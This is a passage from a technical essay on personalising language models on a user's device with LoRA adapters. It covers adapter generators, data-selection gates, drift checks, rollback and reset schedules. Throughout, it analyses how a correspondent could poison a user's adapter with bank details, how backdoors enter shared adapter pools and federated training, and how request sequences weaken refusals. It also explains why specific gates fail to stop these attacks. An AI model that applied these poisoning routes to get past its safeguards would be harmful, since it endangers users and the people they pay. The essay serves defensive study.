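Xie and colleagues' WASP, which held up well over long streams of text, also generates adapters, but it keeps a record of the user so that it needn't reread old messages. The record has a separate entry for every row of *A* and every column of *B* in each layer. When new text arrives, WASP does the following:

1. It mixes the old record with a fixed starting record.
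2. Entries for the same part of the adapter in different layers exchange information.
3. Each entry draws on the individual tokens of the new text. Google's system, by contrast, averages everything into one list first, which may blur a detail that appears only once.
4. A final set of matrices turns the entries into a LoRA adapter.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat in several blocks. The mixture in step 1 is

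starting state = (1 − Λ) · Z₀ + Λ · Zₜ₋₁

where *Z₀* is the fixed record, *Zₜ₋₁* is the record after the previous update, and Λ is a learned number for each entry. If Λ were 0.8, the direct contribution of today's record would shrink to 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, after ten updates. The network can still learn to carry information forward in other ways, but one strange week is likely to fade. Ana's contractor writes every few days, so his text would keep refreshing whatever the record had picked up from him.

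WASP can also skip updates to save computation. For each new text, it subtracts the base model's loss from the personal model's loss, and it updates the personal model when the sum of these differences reaches a threshold. The next update therefore comes sooner when the personal model predicts new text badly compared with the base model. An earlier update makes sense when Ana changes jobs, but an attacker's unusual text could also trigger one.

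On writing tasks, WASP's advantage over a shared adapter was again small. It averaged 0.370 ROUGE-1 over six tasks, compared with 0.363 for one adapter shared by all users and 0.360 for adapters trained separately. On three classification tasks, such as choosing a tag for a film, its average accuracy was 74 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the shared adapter and 65 per cent for the separate ones.

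### Shared factors and eight personal numbers

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, first measured how much separately trained adapters have in common. They took 32 directions from one group of users' adapters, out of roughly 4,000 possible directions in a layer's output. Depending on the task, these captured between 54 and 68 per cent of the sum of squared weight changes in other users' adapters, compared with 0.8 per cent for 32 random directions.

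This supports the idea of shared building blocks, but a third to nearly half of each adapter lay outside them. The measurement doesn't show whether that remainder is noise or what makes a person's writing distinctive.

Their system, LINEUP, has two stages:

1. The maker trains 32 factors on many users. Each factor is a small LoRA adapter of rank 4. The user's history selects candidates from the 32, and the current request selects and weights the four that the model uses. Ana could get one mixture for a complaint and another for a birthday message.
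2. A list of eight numbers, the user code, makes a further correction inside the model. An estimate from the history provides the initial code, and gradient training then adjusts it. All the other weights stay fixed.

Two bytes per number bring the user code to 16 bytes. The private adapters in the same comparison had 4.19 million weights each.

With Llama 2 7B as the base model, LINEUP had the best average on all 12 measurements across six tasks. For film tags, its accuracy was 64.5 per cent, compared with 61.9 per cent for private adapters and 47.0 per cent for a model trained on the task but not on the user. The eight trained numbers added very little, since accuracy was still 63.4 per cent without the whole second stage. Giving each user a random set of candidate factors lowered accuracy to 49.7 per cent, so most of the personalisation came from choosing the right shared factors.

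A poisoned history can therefore affect which factors the model uses as well as the eight numbers. Even so, choosing factors at random left accuracy slightly above that of the unpersonalised model. Bad choices within this family seem to lose the benefit of personalisation but do little further damage, at least when nobody picks them maliciously.

LINEUP's storage savings disappear on a personal device. Sui and colleagues calculate that 1,024 users would together need 151 megabytes with LINEUP, compared with 8.6 gigabytes with private adapters. Nearly all of the 151 megabytes is shared between users, so Ana's laptop would have to store almost that much for her alone. A private adapter would take up about 8 megabytes.

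### Testing the family in advance

A restricted family also lets the maker test many of the possible adapters before shipping the device. There are 35,960 ways to choose four factors out of 32. A maker could run a short set of safety prompts on each combination with equal weights, then sample other weights and user codes. Testing every combination of just three values for each of Polly's 128 coordinates would require about 10⁶¹ tests.

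The two methods also differ in how much they restrict the coefficients. LINEUP's four weights are positive and add up to one, so the mixture can't be larger than the largest factor in it. Polly allows negative and very large coefficients, and he acknowledges that some of the resulting combinations are unlike any real adapter. A cap on the coefficients would remove the most extreme of these.

Neither precaution removes harm that comes from ordinary building blocks. A block that shortens letters may, in large amounts, also remove the warning from an answer about medicine doses. Every useful adapter in the pool might need that block. The maker may also be unable to separate out the harmful part, since *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* argues that the directions in a model's weights that matter for safety overlap with those for general learning.

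### Poison in the shared parts

All three designs rely somewhat less on Ana's data being trustworthy and more on the maker's. Polly states that his protection assumes a trustworthy pool. Public collections are a doubtful source for such a pool, because they contain hundreds of thousands of adapters, which people often use after only a quick check. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably put backdoors into adapters of this kind.

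If one of the 196 adapters in a pool contains a backdoor, their average contains only about half a per cent of it, which may have no effect. But the harmful direction may be among the building blocks, and an attacker who can influence Ana's data could then increase its coefficient. The restriction would help the attacker, who would have 128 coordinates to search instead of hundreds of thousands of weights.

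A maker can screen the pool first. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looks for unusual patterns in an adapter's matrices, such as a change concentrated in very few directions, without running the model. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, it reports 97 per cent accuracy with under 2 per cent false alarms. If 97 per cent is the share of all 500 adapters classified correctly, the method made 15 errors. At most seven of those were false alarms, so it missed at least eight poisoned adapters. Discarding a few good adapters does the maker little harm, but a single missed poisoned adapter could be enough for the attack on Ana.

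People whose data are used to train a hypernetwork could poison it. Augenstein and colleagues recommend training on real users' data, so that fewer of the people who later use the system differ from those it was trained on. They would use federated learning, with the computation in a sealed part of a server that keeps the data private. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes an attack on a common form of federated LoRA training, in which devices send the matrices *A* and *B* separately. Each matrix can look harmless while their product, which nobody checks, does damage. The arrangement Augenstein and colleagues propose may avoid this attack, because the server would compute the gradients itself. However, participants would still supply the text, and a contractor who writes to thousands of landlords could get his message into many of their datasets at once. A poisoned hypernetwork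 would affect everyone who uses it, whereas a poisoned private adapter mainly affects one person and those she writes to.

### Unusual users

The restriction that blocks an attacker's unusual text also blocks unusual text from an honest user. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their hypernetwork relies on new users resembling those in its training data or falling between them. They expect it to serve an "iconoclastic" user poorly, and think only gradient training could help such a user much. Polly found the same trade-off in his experiments, where ordinary LoRA did better on tasks the pool covered poorly.

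Average scores can hide this problem. If a hypernetwork helps 87 per cent of reviewers, the other 13 per cent may have missed out through chance in the sampling, or they may include everyone who writes in a dialect. Augenstein and colleagues don't break the results down by kind of user, though they say further study should look for cases where the method works badly.

A maker could add a wider range of people to the pool, or give each user a small unrestricted adapter beside the restricted one. Either change would help Ana write to her brother in Slovene with the right nickname and jokes. But a wider pool gives attackers more behaviours to aim for, and an unrestricted adapter can learn an account number as easily as a nickname. The unrestricted adapter would therefore need its own update limits and a gate on its training data.

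## Choosing which interactions may train the adapter

Most gates that researchers have tested admit or reject text for adapter training based on how well a model predicts it. This suits a private device because it needs no labels and nobody has to read Ana's mail.

Suppose Ana's sent mail for one week contains three unusual texts. One is her first formal letter for the law firm, which reflects a new preference. Another is a garbled parking notice that she pasted into a reply by mistake. The third is an attack that quotes the contractor's bank details. All three have a high loss because the adapter gave them a low probability. The device should learn only from the letter, but it can't identify the letter by its loss. A gate that uses loss alone will either reject or admit all three, depending on whether it filters out or favours surprising text.

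### Preferring familiar text

The simplest rule that favours familiar text is a trimmed loss. The device ranks the day's messages by loss and leaves out the highest, say the worst tenth. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, use a gentler version, which keeps every example but gives it the weight

weight = exp(−loss / median loss)

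where both losses come from the original model. If the median is 2.5, a message with a loss of 2.5 gets a weight of 0.37, and gibberish with a loss of 6.0 gets 0.09. Since the adapter plays no part in this calculation, an attacker can't raise the weight of his later messages by getting a few early ones into the adapter.

When Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on mathematics, the weighting lowered accuracy on a related mathematics test by 0.8 per cent but preserved 5.4 per cent more accuracy on general material. The trade-off was larger in an image model. Ordinary training on new images reduced its accuracy on the old ones from 70 to 20 per cent. With the weighting, accuracy on the old images fell only to 65 per cent, but accuracy on the new ones was 5 points lower than with ordinary training.

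In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) apply the same preference to single tokens. They leave a token out of the loss if its perplexity under the original model is above 2.5, meaning that the model gave it a probability below 40 per cent. After ordinary LoRA training on programming problems, Llama 3 8B lost 35 per cent of its accuracy on other tasks. With the high-perplexity tokens left out, it lost 0.2 per cent and did slightly better at programming, even though the rule typically removed 20 to 24 per cent of the tokens.

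This rule might well stop Ana's adapter from memorising the contractor's account number, though nobody has tested that. If the base model gives each digit a probability of one in ten, every digit has a perplexity of 10 and the rule excludes it from the loss. A rule that scores whole messages could easily miss the number. The reviews in Augenstein and colleagues' experiment had a perplexity of about 18 even after training, so a random digit is more predictable than an average token of a review.

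The programming and mathematics solutions had average perplexities of only 4.8 and 2.5, so a threshold of 2.5 would probably remove far more of a person's prose than of those solutions, including the words that make the prose personal, such as the nickname Ana uses for her brother.

Some gates use the adapted model's confidence instead. CAMA, the method in Kim and Kim's tests that mixes old texts into each update, computes the model's average confidence on the previous period's texts and admits only new texts on which the model's confidence is above that average. CAMA did well on abstracts and badly on raw Amazon reviews, but because it also trains on old texts, it is hard to tell how much the gate contributed to either result.

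On Ana's laptop, a confidence gate might reject all of her law-firm letters because the model's confidence in them would fall below last month's average, and the adapter would never adjust to them. The gate would also favour the model's own text. It would admit the curt drafts that Ana sent unchanged in a hurry and reject the replies she rewrote.

### Preferring surprising text

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, argue for the opposite preference. Their method, TLM, trains a LoRA adapter on users' requests without needing any answers. The idea is that a model that gets better at predicting the questions in a field will also get better at answering them. Each request gets the weight

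weight = 0.1 × P/P₀ if P is above P₀, and 0 otherwise

*P* is the perplexity of the request under the current model, and P₀ is a threshold of e³, or about 20. Training skips a request with a perplexity of 15 and gives one with a perplexity of 40 a weight of 0.2. Hu and colleagues reason that a model has little left to learn from text it already predicts well, and that training on such text may cause over-fitting.

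The evidence for this selection rule is limited. Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on questions about geography, agriculture, medicine and finance. Training on every request raised the average score, a variant of ROUGE-L, from 0.172 to 0.250. Adding the selection rule raised it only to 0.254. The rule skipped fewer than 5 per cent of the requests, so the experiment is a weak test of the effect of skipping.

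Skipping mattered more when the model learned while answering, as it might on a personal device. Only 1,514 of 5,000 requests led to a training step, because others became familiar as the model learned. The rule therefore limits further training. Scores still rose in all four subjects, but in three of them the gain was less than half as large as when the model trained on the whole set first.

Hu and colleagues also tested EATA, an older method that favours confident predictions. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version adapted to language models as selecting samples by entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. EATA did very badly, reducing Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 76 to 2.5 per cent. But this is weak evidence against confidence gates, because EATA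 also trains the model to become more certain of its own output, right or wrong. Tent, which does this without a gate, also did badly on most tasks. In the test of learning while answering, EATA's gate let through 4,943 of 5,000 requests.

TLM's gate offers little protection against an attacker. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four models with sequences of requests designed to weaken their refusals. With the usual threshold, the gate skipped at most 2 per cent of these requests. Lowering the threshold to a perplexity of 1, which lets almost everything through, changed the attack's success rate by no more than 4 percentage points.

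### SPRInG's score

Kim and Kim try to combine the two preferences. For each text, SPRInG compares the probability under the base model with the probability under the model with its current adapter:

score = (log p_base − log p_adapted) + α · log p_base

Each log *p* is the mean log-likelihood per token, so long texts are not at a disadvantage. The part in brackets measures novelty. If the adapter already predicts a text better than the base model does, it has presumably learned what is personal about the text, and this part is negative. The last part measures plausibility, since typing errors and pasted fragments have a low probability under the base model. Kim and Kim set α to 1, which gives

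score = 2 log p_base − log p_adapted

The table applies this formula to four invented texts and also lists their weights under Sanyal and colleagues' rule (with a median loss of 2.5) and under TLM. Hu and colleagues chose TLM's threshold for requests, so its weights for letters are only illustrative.

| Text | log p_base | log p_adapted | SPRInG score | Sanyal weight | TLM weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
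| Familiar note to a tenant | −2.5 | −1.8 | −3.2 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Formal letter, a new preference | −2.2 | −2.6 | −1.8 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Gibberish | −6.0 | −6.3 | −5.7 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| Fluent text planted by the contractor | −2.2 | −2.6 | −1.8 | 0.41 | 0 |

SPRInG correctly ranks the letter above the familiar note and the gibberish. Without the plausibility part, the letter would score only slightly higher than the gibberish (0.4 versus 0.3). TLM's rule would select only the gibberish for training.

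The formula can't separate the letter from the planted text. If the contractor writes fluent, ordinary English that the adapter doesn't yet predict, his text can have the same two likelihoods as the letter and therefore the same score. This is an inference from the formula, which Kim and Kim did not test against an attacker. They do warn that responsive adaptation risks preference poisoning, and recommend safety filters and anomaly detection.

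SPRInG also has no absolute standard for admission, so it always trains on the highest-scoring 30 per cent of a period's texts, even if all the texts are poor. If the contractor's words appear in 10 of Ana's 100 texts, and all 10 are among the 30 that the gate selects, those texts make up a third of the training data, compared with a tenth without the gate.

The plausibility part may also reject Ana's own voice. Kim and Kim's examples of low-quality texts that their score filtered out include a review of porch-swing springs that digresses about neighbourhood children, raccoons and ants. They object that these anecdotes give no information about how useful the product is. But the anecdotes may be the best part of the review for training a personal adapter.

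### How much the selection helps

Kim and Kim compared their selection with three alternatives, using the adapter alone. They averaged ROUGE-1 over the four later periods for the same researchers and reviewers as before.

| Texts used for each update | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% by score | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Bottom 30% by score | 0.284 | 0.309 |

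Training on the top-ranked 30 per cent of abstracts improved the model's score by 0.024 over training on all of them. A random 30 per cent gave half that improvement, so half came from training on less. On reviews, a random selection gave nearly all of the small gain. The largest difference came from training on the lowest-ranked abstracts, which left the model well below the base model's 0.301. The ranking may therefore be more useful for keeping out bad texts than for finding the best ones.

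A smaller test on 20 researchers also suggests that the amount of training matters. Using half of the texts scored best for researchers with shorter histories, at 0.329, and using a tenth scored best for those with longer histories, at 0.326. The two groups averaged about 106 and 242 available texts per period. If the 20 researchers were typical of their groups, every setting that used fewer than about 75 texts scored at least 0.320, and those that used more than 100 scored at most 0.312. Simply limiting the number of texts per update might therefore achieve much of what the selection does.

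It is also unclear whether the novelty part of the score helps. When Kim and Kim ranked texts by plausibility alone, ROUGE-1 on abstracts was 0.323, compared with 0.324 for novelty alone and for both together. They note that the two parts mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.66 on abstracts and 0.32 on reviews. Some agreement is inevitable because log p_base appears in both.

High-scoring texts also tended to be ones the adapted model predicted well. The rank correlation between the score and the loss under the adapted model was −0.70 on abstracts and −0.34 on reviews. SPRInG is meant to find new preferences, but on this data it behaved much like a rule that prefers familiar text. Its selection also didn't beat CAMA's confidence gate. CAMA scored 0.337 on abstracts, compared with 0.324 for SPRInG's adapter alone, and the two were almost level on reviews.

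### Keeping hard cases outside the weights

Some things are worth remembering but too rare for an adapter to learn well. SPRInG keeps these as text in a replay buffer, a small store of up to 50 past interactions:

1. After training, the device scores the selected texts again with the new adapter, together with those already in the buffer.
2. It keeps the 50 with the highest scores, which are plausible texts that the adapter still hasn't absorbed.
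3. When a new request arrives, a keyword search finds the two most similar texts in the buffer.
4. A relevance gate drops any match below a threshold.
5. If a match remains, the model computes the next token's probabilities twice, once from the request alone and once with the old texts in the prompt. It averages the two sets of probabilities and picks the likeliest token.

Suppose Ana asks the model to draft a letter to her brother. The model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.6 and his nickname 0.05 when the prompt contains only her request. When the prompt also includes an old letter, "Dear" gets 0.05 and the nickname gets 0.9. The averages are 0.325 for "Dear" and 0.475 for the nickname, so the draft opens with the nickname.

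Kim and Kim added the parts of the system one at a time and measured ROUGE-1.

| System | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| With the adapter | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| With old texts as well | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| With the relevance gate as well | 0.350 | 0.326 |

On abstracts, old texts improved scores slightly more than the adapter did. On reviews, they helped most when the gate removed irrelevant ones, which left only 41 per cent of requests using any. The averaging was essential, because scores fell to 0.294 and 0.276, below the base model, when Kim and Kim used only the probabilities computed with old texts in the prompt. The benefit of combining the two approaches agrees with earlier findings, cited in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), that the gains from fine-tuning add to those from retrieval.

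Running the model twice made each token take 62 to 65 per cent longer than with the base model on a desktop graphics card. Averaging only when the prediction was uncertain cut the increase to between 11 and 15 per cent but lowered ROUGE-1 by about 0.01. Kim and Kim did not measure the delay on a phone.

An advantage of a buffer is that Ana can read it and delete texts from it. In SPRInG, however, a text can enter the buffer only after it has trained the adapter, so deleting the contractor's message would not undo its effect on the weights. A more cautious device could put doubtful texts in the buffer without training on them. The contractor's message could still do harm there, because a keyword search for a payment instruction would probably find it. But deleting the message would end the harm.

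### Gates based on content

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling On-Device Large Language Model Personalization with Self-Supervised Data Selection and Synthesis*, designed an early content gate for devices with little storage. It gives each conversation three scores:

- how much information its embedding contains (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text)
- how many of its words appear in stored lists, such as names of drugs or words for emotions
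- how much it differs from stored conversations on the same topic

When the store is full, a new conversation can replace an old one only if it scores higher on all three measures. The device then asks the user whether the assistant's answer was acceptable and, if not, what would have been better.

In simulations with public datasets, Qin and colleagues report ROUGE-1 up to 38 per cent higher than with simpler ways of filling the store. But the three scores are higher for informative text, and a planted message can be very informative. The model also writes three variations of each stored conversation before training, so the adapter would train on four versions of a planted message. Asking Ana protects better if she reads carefully, but she would soon tire of frequent questions.

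Other content rules could protect her more directly. A device could replace every account number and password with a placeholder before training. This would keep tenants' details and the contractor's number out of the adapter without having to judge his intentions. It wouldn't block an instruction in ordinary words, such as a line about always paying him first.

Safety classifiers, which look for harmful requests, could also screen interactions. One with eight billion weights flagged all 100 of Feng and colleagues' attack sequences before the final request. But those sequences became openly harmful, and such a classifier would not normally flag a message containing bank details. A phone would also need a much smaller classifier.

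### Gates based on who wrote the text

A device can often record where text came from, because typing, pasting, quoting and accepting a draft are different events in an e-mail program. It could then train only on the words that Ana typed. The rest of the message would stay in the model's input as context but would not count towards the loss. This masking is simple, and Feng and colleagues did something similar when they computed the loss only on the words of the user's request, not the surrounding formatting.

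Such a gate would exclude the contractor's quoted details and the drafts Ana sent unchanged. It would not help if she copied his account number by hand, or if somebody else typed on her laptop. Dictation and automatic completion would need their own rules.

Choosing training text by likelihood score also requires a record of who wrote it. When Kim and Kim replaced two periods of a researcher's abstracts with a stranger's, SPRInG still selected the top-scoring 30 per cent and trained the researcher's adapter on them. Its formula has no term for authorship, so text written by someone who borrowed the user's laptop can score the same as text that reflects a real change in the user's preferences.

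A device could compare writing styles to detect a stranger, but people's own styles also change, as they did for the researchers and reviewers in Kim and Kim's study. A strict style check would eventually reject the owner unless the device kept updating it, and updating it would give a patient impostor the chance to shift it gradually toward their own style.

### Gates based on repetition across days

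Because a real habit should recur and most accidents do not, a device could hold back new patterns until they have appeared on, say, three different days within a week. An accidental pattern with a 2 per cent chance of appearing on any given day passes this test in about one week in 4,000. A habit that Ana shows on 60 per cent of days passes in 90 per cent of weeks. Both figures assume that the days are independent, which is doubtful for a week in which she writes to everyone about a broken lift.

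No published experiment seems to test this kind of rule on a personal adapter. TLM's rule does the opposite, training on a text while it is new to the model and stopping once it becomes familiar. Feng and colleagues recorded this with an attack that repeated much the same instruction. By the fourth update, the median perplexity of the attack's requests had fallen below TLM's usual threshold, but the model had already learned the instruction.

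Counting days would only delay the contractor. If his words appear in Ana's mail every third day, they pass the test within a week. Looking for identical messages would also miss him if he varied his wording. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, sending the same harmful request on every turn was much less effective than sending a series of different requests that led up to it.

A stronger rule would count recipients as well as days. Ana's formal style appears in letters to many people, whereas the contractor's bank details mostly appear in her replies to him. If the device required a pattern to appear in messages to at least three recipients, the contractor would need help from other people or a way to get his text into her other correspondence. The rule would also exclude her brother's nickname, which she uses with nobody else, so the device would have to keep the nickname in the buffer.

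## Checking, undoing and restarting an adapter

Some bad text will get past any gate, and even good text can make an adapter worse. A device can therefore test each new adapter before Ana uses it:

1. It saves a copy of the current adapter and trains the update.
2. It runs the reference set through the model twice, once with the new adapter and once with the adapter switched off.
3. It compares the two sets of next-token probabilities.
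4. It accepts the new adapter, reverts to the saved copy, or resets the adapter to zero, which leaves the base model as shipped.

For the third step, Paula and colleagues use three measurements. One is the KL divergence from the base model. Another is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens:

entropy = −Σ q(y) · ln q(y)

The last is the margin, ln q₁ − ln q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The margin is zero when both are equally likely.

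Entropy and margin measure how concentrated the model's predictions are, regardless of which words it favours. Suppose the base model ends an e-mail with "Regards" 90 per cent of the time and "Cheers" 10 per cent, and the adapter reverses the two. Entropy stays at 0.33 and the margin at 2.2, while the KL divergence is 1.76. Once the divergence has risen, entropy and margin help to distinguish a model whose predictions have become more spread out from one that strongly favours a new prediction.

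### Three models, three tasks

Paula and colleagues tested this kind of check on Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 3.5 0.8B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each model learned three tasks in turn: judging whether central bankers' statements favoured higher or lower interest rates, answering school science questions, and arithmetic. Each task had 500 training examples, and a single LoRA adapter carried over from one task to the next. They ran the experiment with three random seeds on a desktop graphics card, then repeated it with the tasks in reverse order.

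For the original order, the table shows average accuracy on all three tasks and KL divergence on the reference set. The accuracies before training are calculated from the gains that Paula and colleagues report.

| | Before training | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: accuracy | 0.404 | 0.522 | 0.438 | 0.320 |
| Gemma: KL | 0 | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 |
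| Qwen: accuracy | 0.380 | 0.524 | 0.610 | 0.591 |
| Qwen: KL | 0 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 |
| Llama: accuracy | 0.425 | 0.537 | 0.578 | 0.485 |
| Llama: KL | 0 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 |

It is hard to choose the divergence at which an alarm should go off. Gemma looks like a good case for an alarm, since its accuracy fell from 0.522 to 0.320 as its divergence rose from 3.0 to 8.0. But a limit of 3 would have rejected five of the nine adapters, four of which scored higher than their own base model. A limit of 5 would have rejected only Gemma's last adapter, which was worse than no adapter. In the reverse order, though, Gemma finished with a divergence of 7.4 and an accuracy of 0.407, which was about as accurate as before any training.

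A divergence of 8 is very large. The adapted model would reach it by always beginning its reply with a token to which the base model gave a probability of 1 in 3,000. The training format may be partly responsible. Paula and colleagues cut the arithmetic answers down to the final number, so the adapter probably learned to begin with a number where the base model would begin with an explanation. That would produce a large divergence in a check of only the first token. The missing working might also explain why all three models got worse at arithmetic when trained on it, though nobody has tested this. Ana's adapter could trigger the same warning just by leaving out greetings, which changes the first word of every e-mail.

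The other measurements were inconsistent. Gemma's entropy rose by 1.5 and its margin fell by 7.8, so its predictions had become much less certain. After the arithmetic task, Llama's accuracy was 9 points lower than after the previous task, but its margin was slightly above its starting value, so a device that monitored only the margin would have missed the drop.

### Why there is no threshold yet

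Across all 18 adapters from both orders, KL divergence correlated with accuracy at −0.68, so adapters further from their base model tended to do worse. The correlation was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 in the reverse order. These numbers are fragile because each order has only nine adapters. Leaving out Gemma's last adapter weakens the −0.85 to about −0.57. The nine adapters are not independent, but even if they were, a measured correlation of −0.29 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.80 to +0.47.

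Paula and colleagues treat divergence as a description of what has happened to a model. They say it needs further validation before anyone uses it to set thresholds for intervention, and they leave automatic reverting to future work. They also did not test quantised models, which phones would normally use.

A maker needs a threshold for only one base model, which is somewhat easier to find than one that works across several. It could train adapters on the writing of several hundred consenting users, measure each adapter's divergence and quality, and look for a level of divergence above which quality usually falls. If there is no such level, the device should use divergence only as a reason to run a longer test.

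### What 100 prompts can miss

Suppose an update damages the answers to 1 per cent of the requests Ana might make, and the device checks 100 prompts drawn at random from all the requests she might make. The chance that the check misses the damage is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. It would miss damage to 3 per cent of requests about 5 per cent of the time, and damage to 0.1 per cent of requests about 90 per cent of the time.

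The average divergence has a sampling error too. If divergence has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. With a measured average of 0.5, the true average could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.7, so a limit of 0.6 would not separate good adapters from bad ones very well.

Using the same prompts every night removes this noise from night-to-night comparisons, but the set will probably keep missing anything it misses on the first night. The device could instead hold a fixed pool of several thousand prompts and draw 100 from it each night. Lasting damage to 1 per cent of requests would then have less than a 1 per cent chance of going undetected for five nights in a row. But the nightly score would be noisier.

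Random prompts are unlikely to reveal the contractor's account number, which appears only when Ana drafts a payment to somebody else. The maker should therefore include prompts about payments, medicine doses and requests that the model should refuse. The device should also look at the largest divergence on any one prompt, because an average can hide it. It should measure divergence beyond the first token, because an account number comes late in a message.

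Questions with known answers provide a more direct test. If 20 of 100 answers change between right and wrong, and 15 of those changes are for the worse, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only 2 per cent of the time. But if the device checks every night, even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means between three and four false alarms a year. If the device reverts automatically, Ana loses a night's learning each time.

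Nobody seems to have published how long such a check takes on a phone, but Song and Tang's measured training times allow a rough estimate. Training Gemma 3 1B on 256 tokens took 9.5 seconds. If running the model without training takes a third as long, 100 prompts of 50 tokens each need about a minute. Running the base model too takes another minute, unless the device has stored the base model's probabilities, which take up about 50 megabytes for a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens.

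Generating whole replies takes longer because the model produces them one token at a time. At 20 tokens a second, 100 replies of 100 tokens take more than eight minutes. A faster method is to feed both versions replies that the base model wrote in advance and compare the probabilities at every position, which might take three minutes per version. This could miss an error that appears only after the adapter has generated an unusual opening, but it seems a reasonable compromise for a nightly check while the device is charging.

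### Going back to a saved adapter

Seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly copies of a rank-4 adapter, at 1.3 megabytes each, take up only about 30 megabytes. If the device trains with Adam, rolling back to a saved copy must also clear or restore Adam's running averages. Otherwise, the first training steps after the rollback would still move the adapter partly in the direction of the rejected update.

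A rollback removes everything the adapter has learned since the copy was saved. Suppose the contractor's details entered the adapter in March and Ana notices in June. The February copy doesn't contain them, but it also lacks three months of training on law-firm letters. If the device has kept those letters, it can train on them again without the contractor's text. It also needs a stricter gate, or his next message will start the same process again.

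Slow damage is harder to undo because it may not be obvious which saved copy to restore. If every nightly change was small enough to pass the check, last week's adapter is almost as bad as today's. Saved copies are also a privacy problem. When Ana deletes a letter about a tenant's debts, any copy trained on that letter may still contain traces of it.

The quickest remedy is to switch the adapter off and fall back to the base model. This loses all personalisation, but only while the adapter is off, so the device can do it immediately and investigate later. If the device could reliably recognise requests where Ana's style matters little, such as payment instructions or questions about medicine, it could also leave those to the base model.

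### Resetting on a schedule

A device can also reset the adapter at fixed intervals, whether or not anything looks wrong. The evidence for this comes from image recognition, where researchers let a classifier update its weights on the unlabelled images it receives, usually by making its predictions more confident. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images with slowly changing distortions.

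On the medium-difficulty streams, a model that never adapted classified 17.3 per cent of images correctly. ETA, which adapts only to images that pass a filter, averaged 1.1 per cent. EATA adds a penalty on distance from the original weights, which raised accuracy to 35.4 per cent, though Hu and colleagues later found EATA very harmful in a language model. Press and colleagues dropped the penalty and instead restored the original weights every 1,000 steps, which raised accuracy to 38.9 per cent.

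EATA was the only earlier weight-training method that outperformed the unadapted model throughout the main test. With another type of image model, however, it scored 38.5 per cent, below the 42.0 per cent achieved without adaptation, while periodically resetting the model gave 50.2 per cent.

The reset interval mattered little as long as it was not too short. In a separate test, accuracy was 42.1 per cent with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7 per cent at 1,000 and 46.4 per cent at 2,000. The model needed about 200 steps to reach its best accuracy on a new distortion, so it performed well for most of a 1,000-step interval. Press and colleagues also found that, without resets, the weights grew markedly only after accuracy had collapsed, so an alarm based on the size of the weights would have gone off too late.

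Ana's device would relearn much more slowly than the image model, which saw 64 new images at each step. Eight messages a night in batches of four allow only two steps, so 200 steps would take 100 nights. A language adapter may need fewer, but a reset makes most sense if the device keeps recent messages and retrains on them immediately. Kim and Kim's latest-period adapter in effect did this. Its performance declined much less than the cumulative adapter's on abstracts, though the two ended almost equal on reviews.

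Resets also limit how far small, repeated changes can add up. In the earlier example with clipped steps, the contractor needed 300 nights to teach the adapter his bank details if he controlled one step a night. A reset every 90 nights would stop him less than a third of the way through, provided the device didn't then retrain on messages containing his text. The same reset would also erase the nickname Ana uses for her brother if she hadn't written to him recently.

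### Resetting when something looks wrong

Later work on images tries to avoid unnecessary resets. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after each scheduled reset, and argues that a single reset interval is unlikely to suit every case. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) uses a penalty that changes with the model's distance from its starting point, and reports better results than periodic resets at every frequency tested.

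Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset a model when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their long-term average. The further the concentration exceeds that average, the more layers they reset, beginning with those nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to start. A penalty then pulls important weights back toward values learned before the reset. They report a 44 per cent improvement over the previous best method on the hardest streams. In Ana's assistant, the equivalent warning sign might be drafts that all start to sound alike, which would be useful to measure when an adapter learns from its own curt drafts.

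Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, uses entropy or KL divergence as the trigger:

score = |today's value − recent average| / recent standard deviation

A score above 2.5 triggers a reset. Over nine streams of a million images each, average accuracy was 41.6 per cent with scheduled resets, 44.2 with the entropy trigger and 43.8 with the KL trigger. Partial resets, which mix the current weights with the original ones, reached only 41.7 per cent with either trigger. For a LoRA adapter, a partial reset means scaling down the adapter's contribution to the weights.

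The threshold had to be set with some care, since accuracy was 43.5 per cent at 2.0 and 42.8 per cent at 3.0. Mishra also warns that the signals may be unreliable when someone manipulates the inputs.

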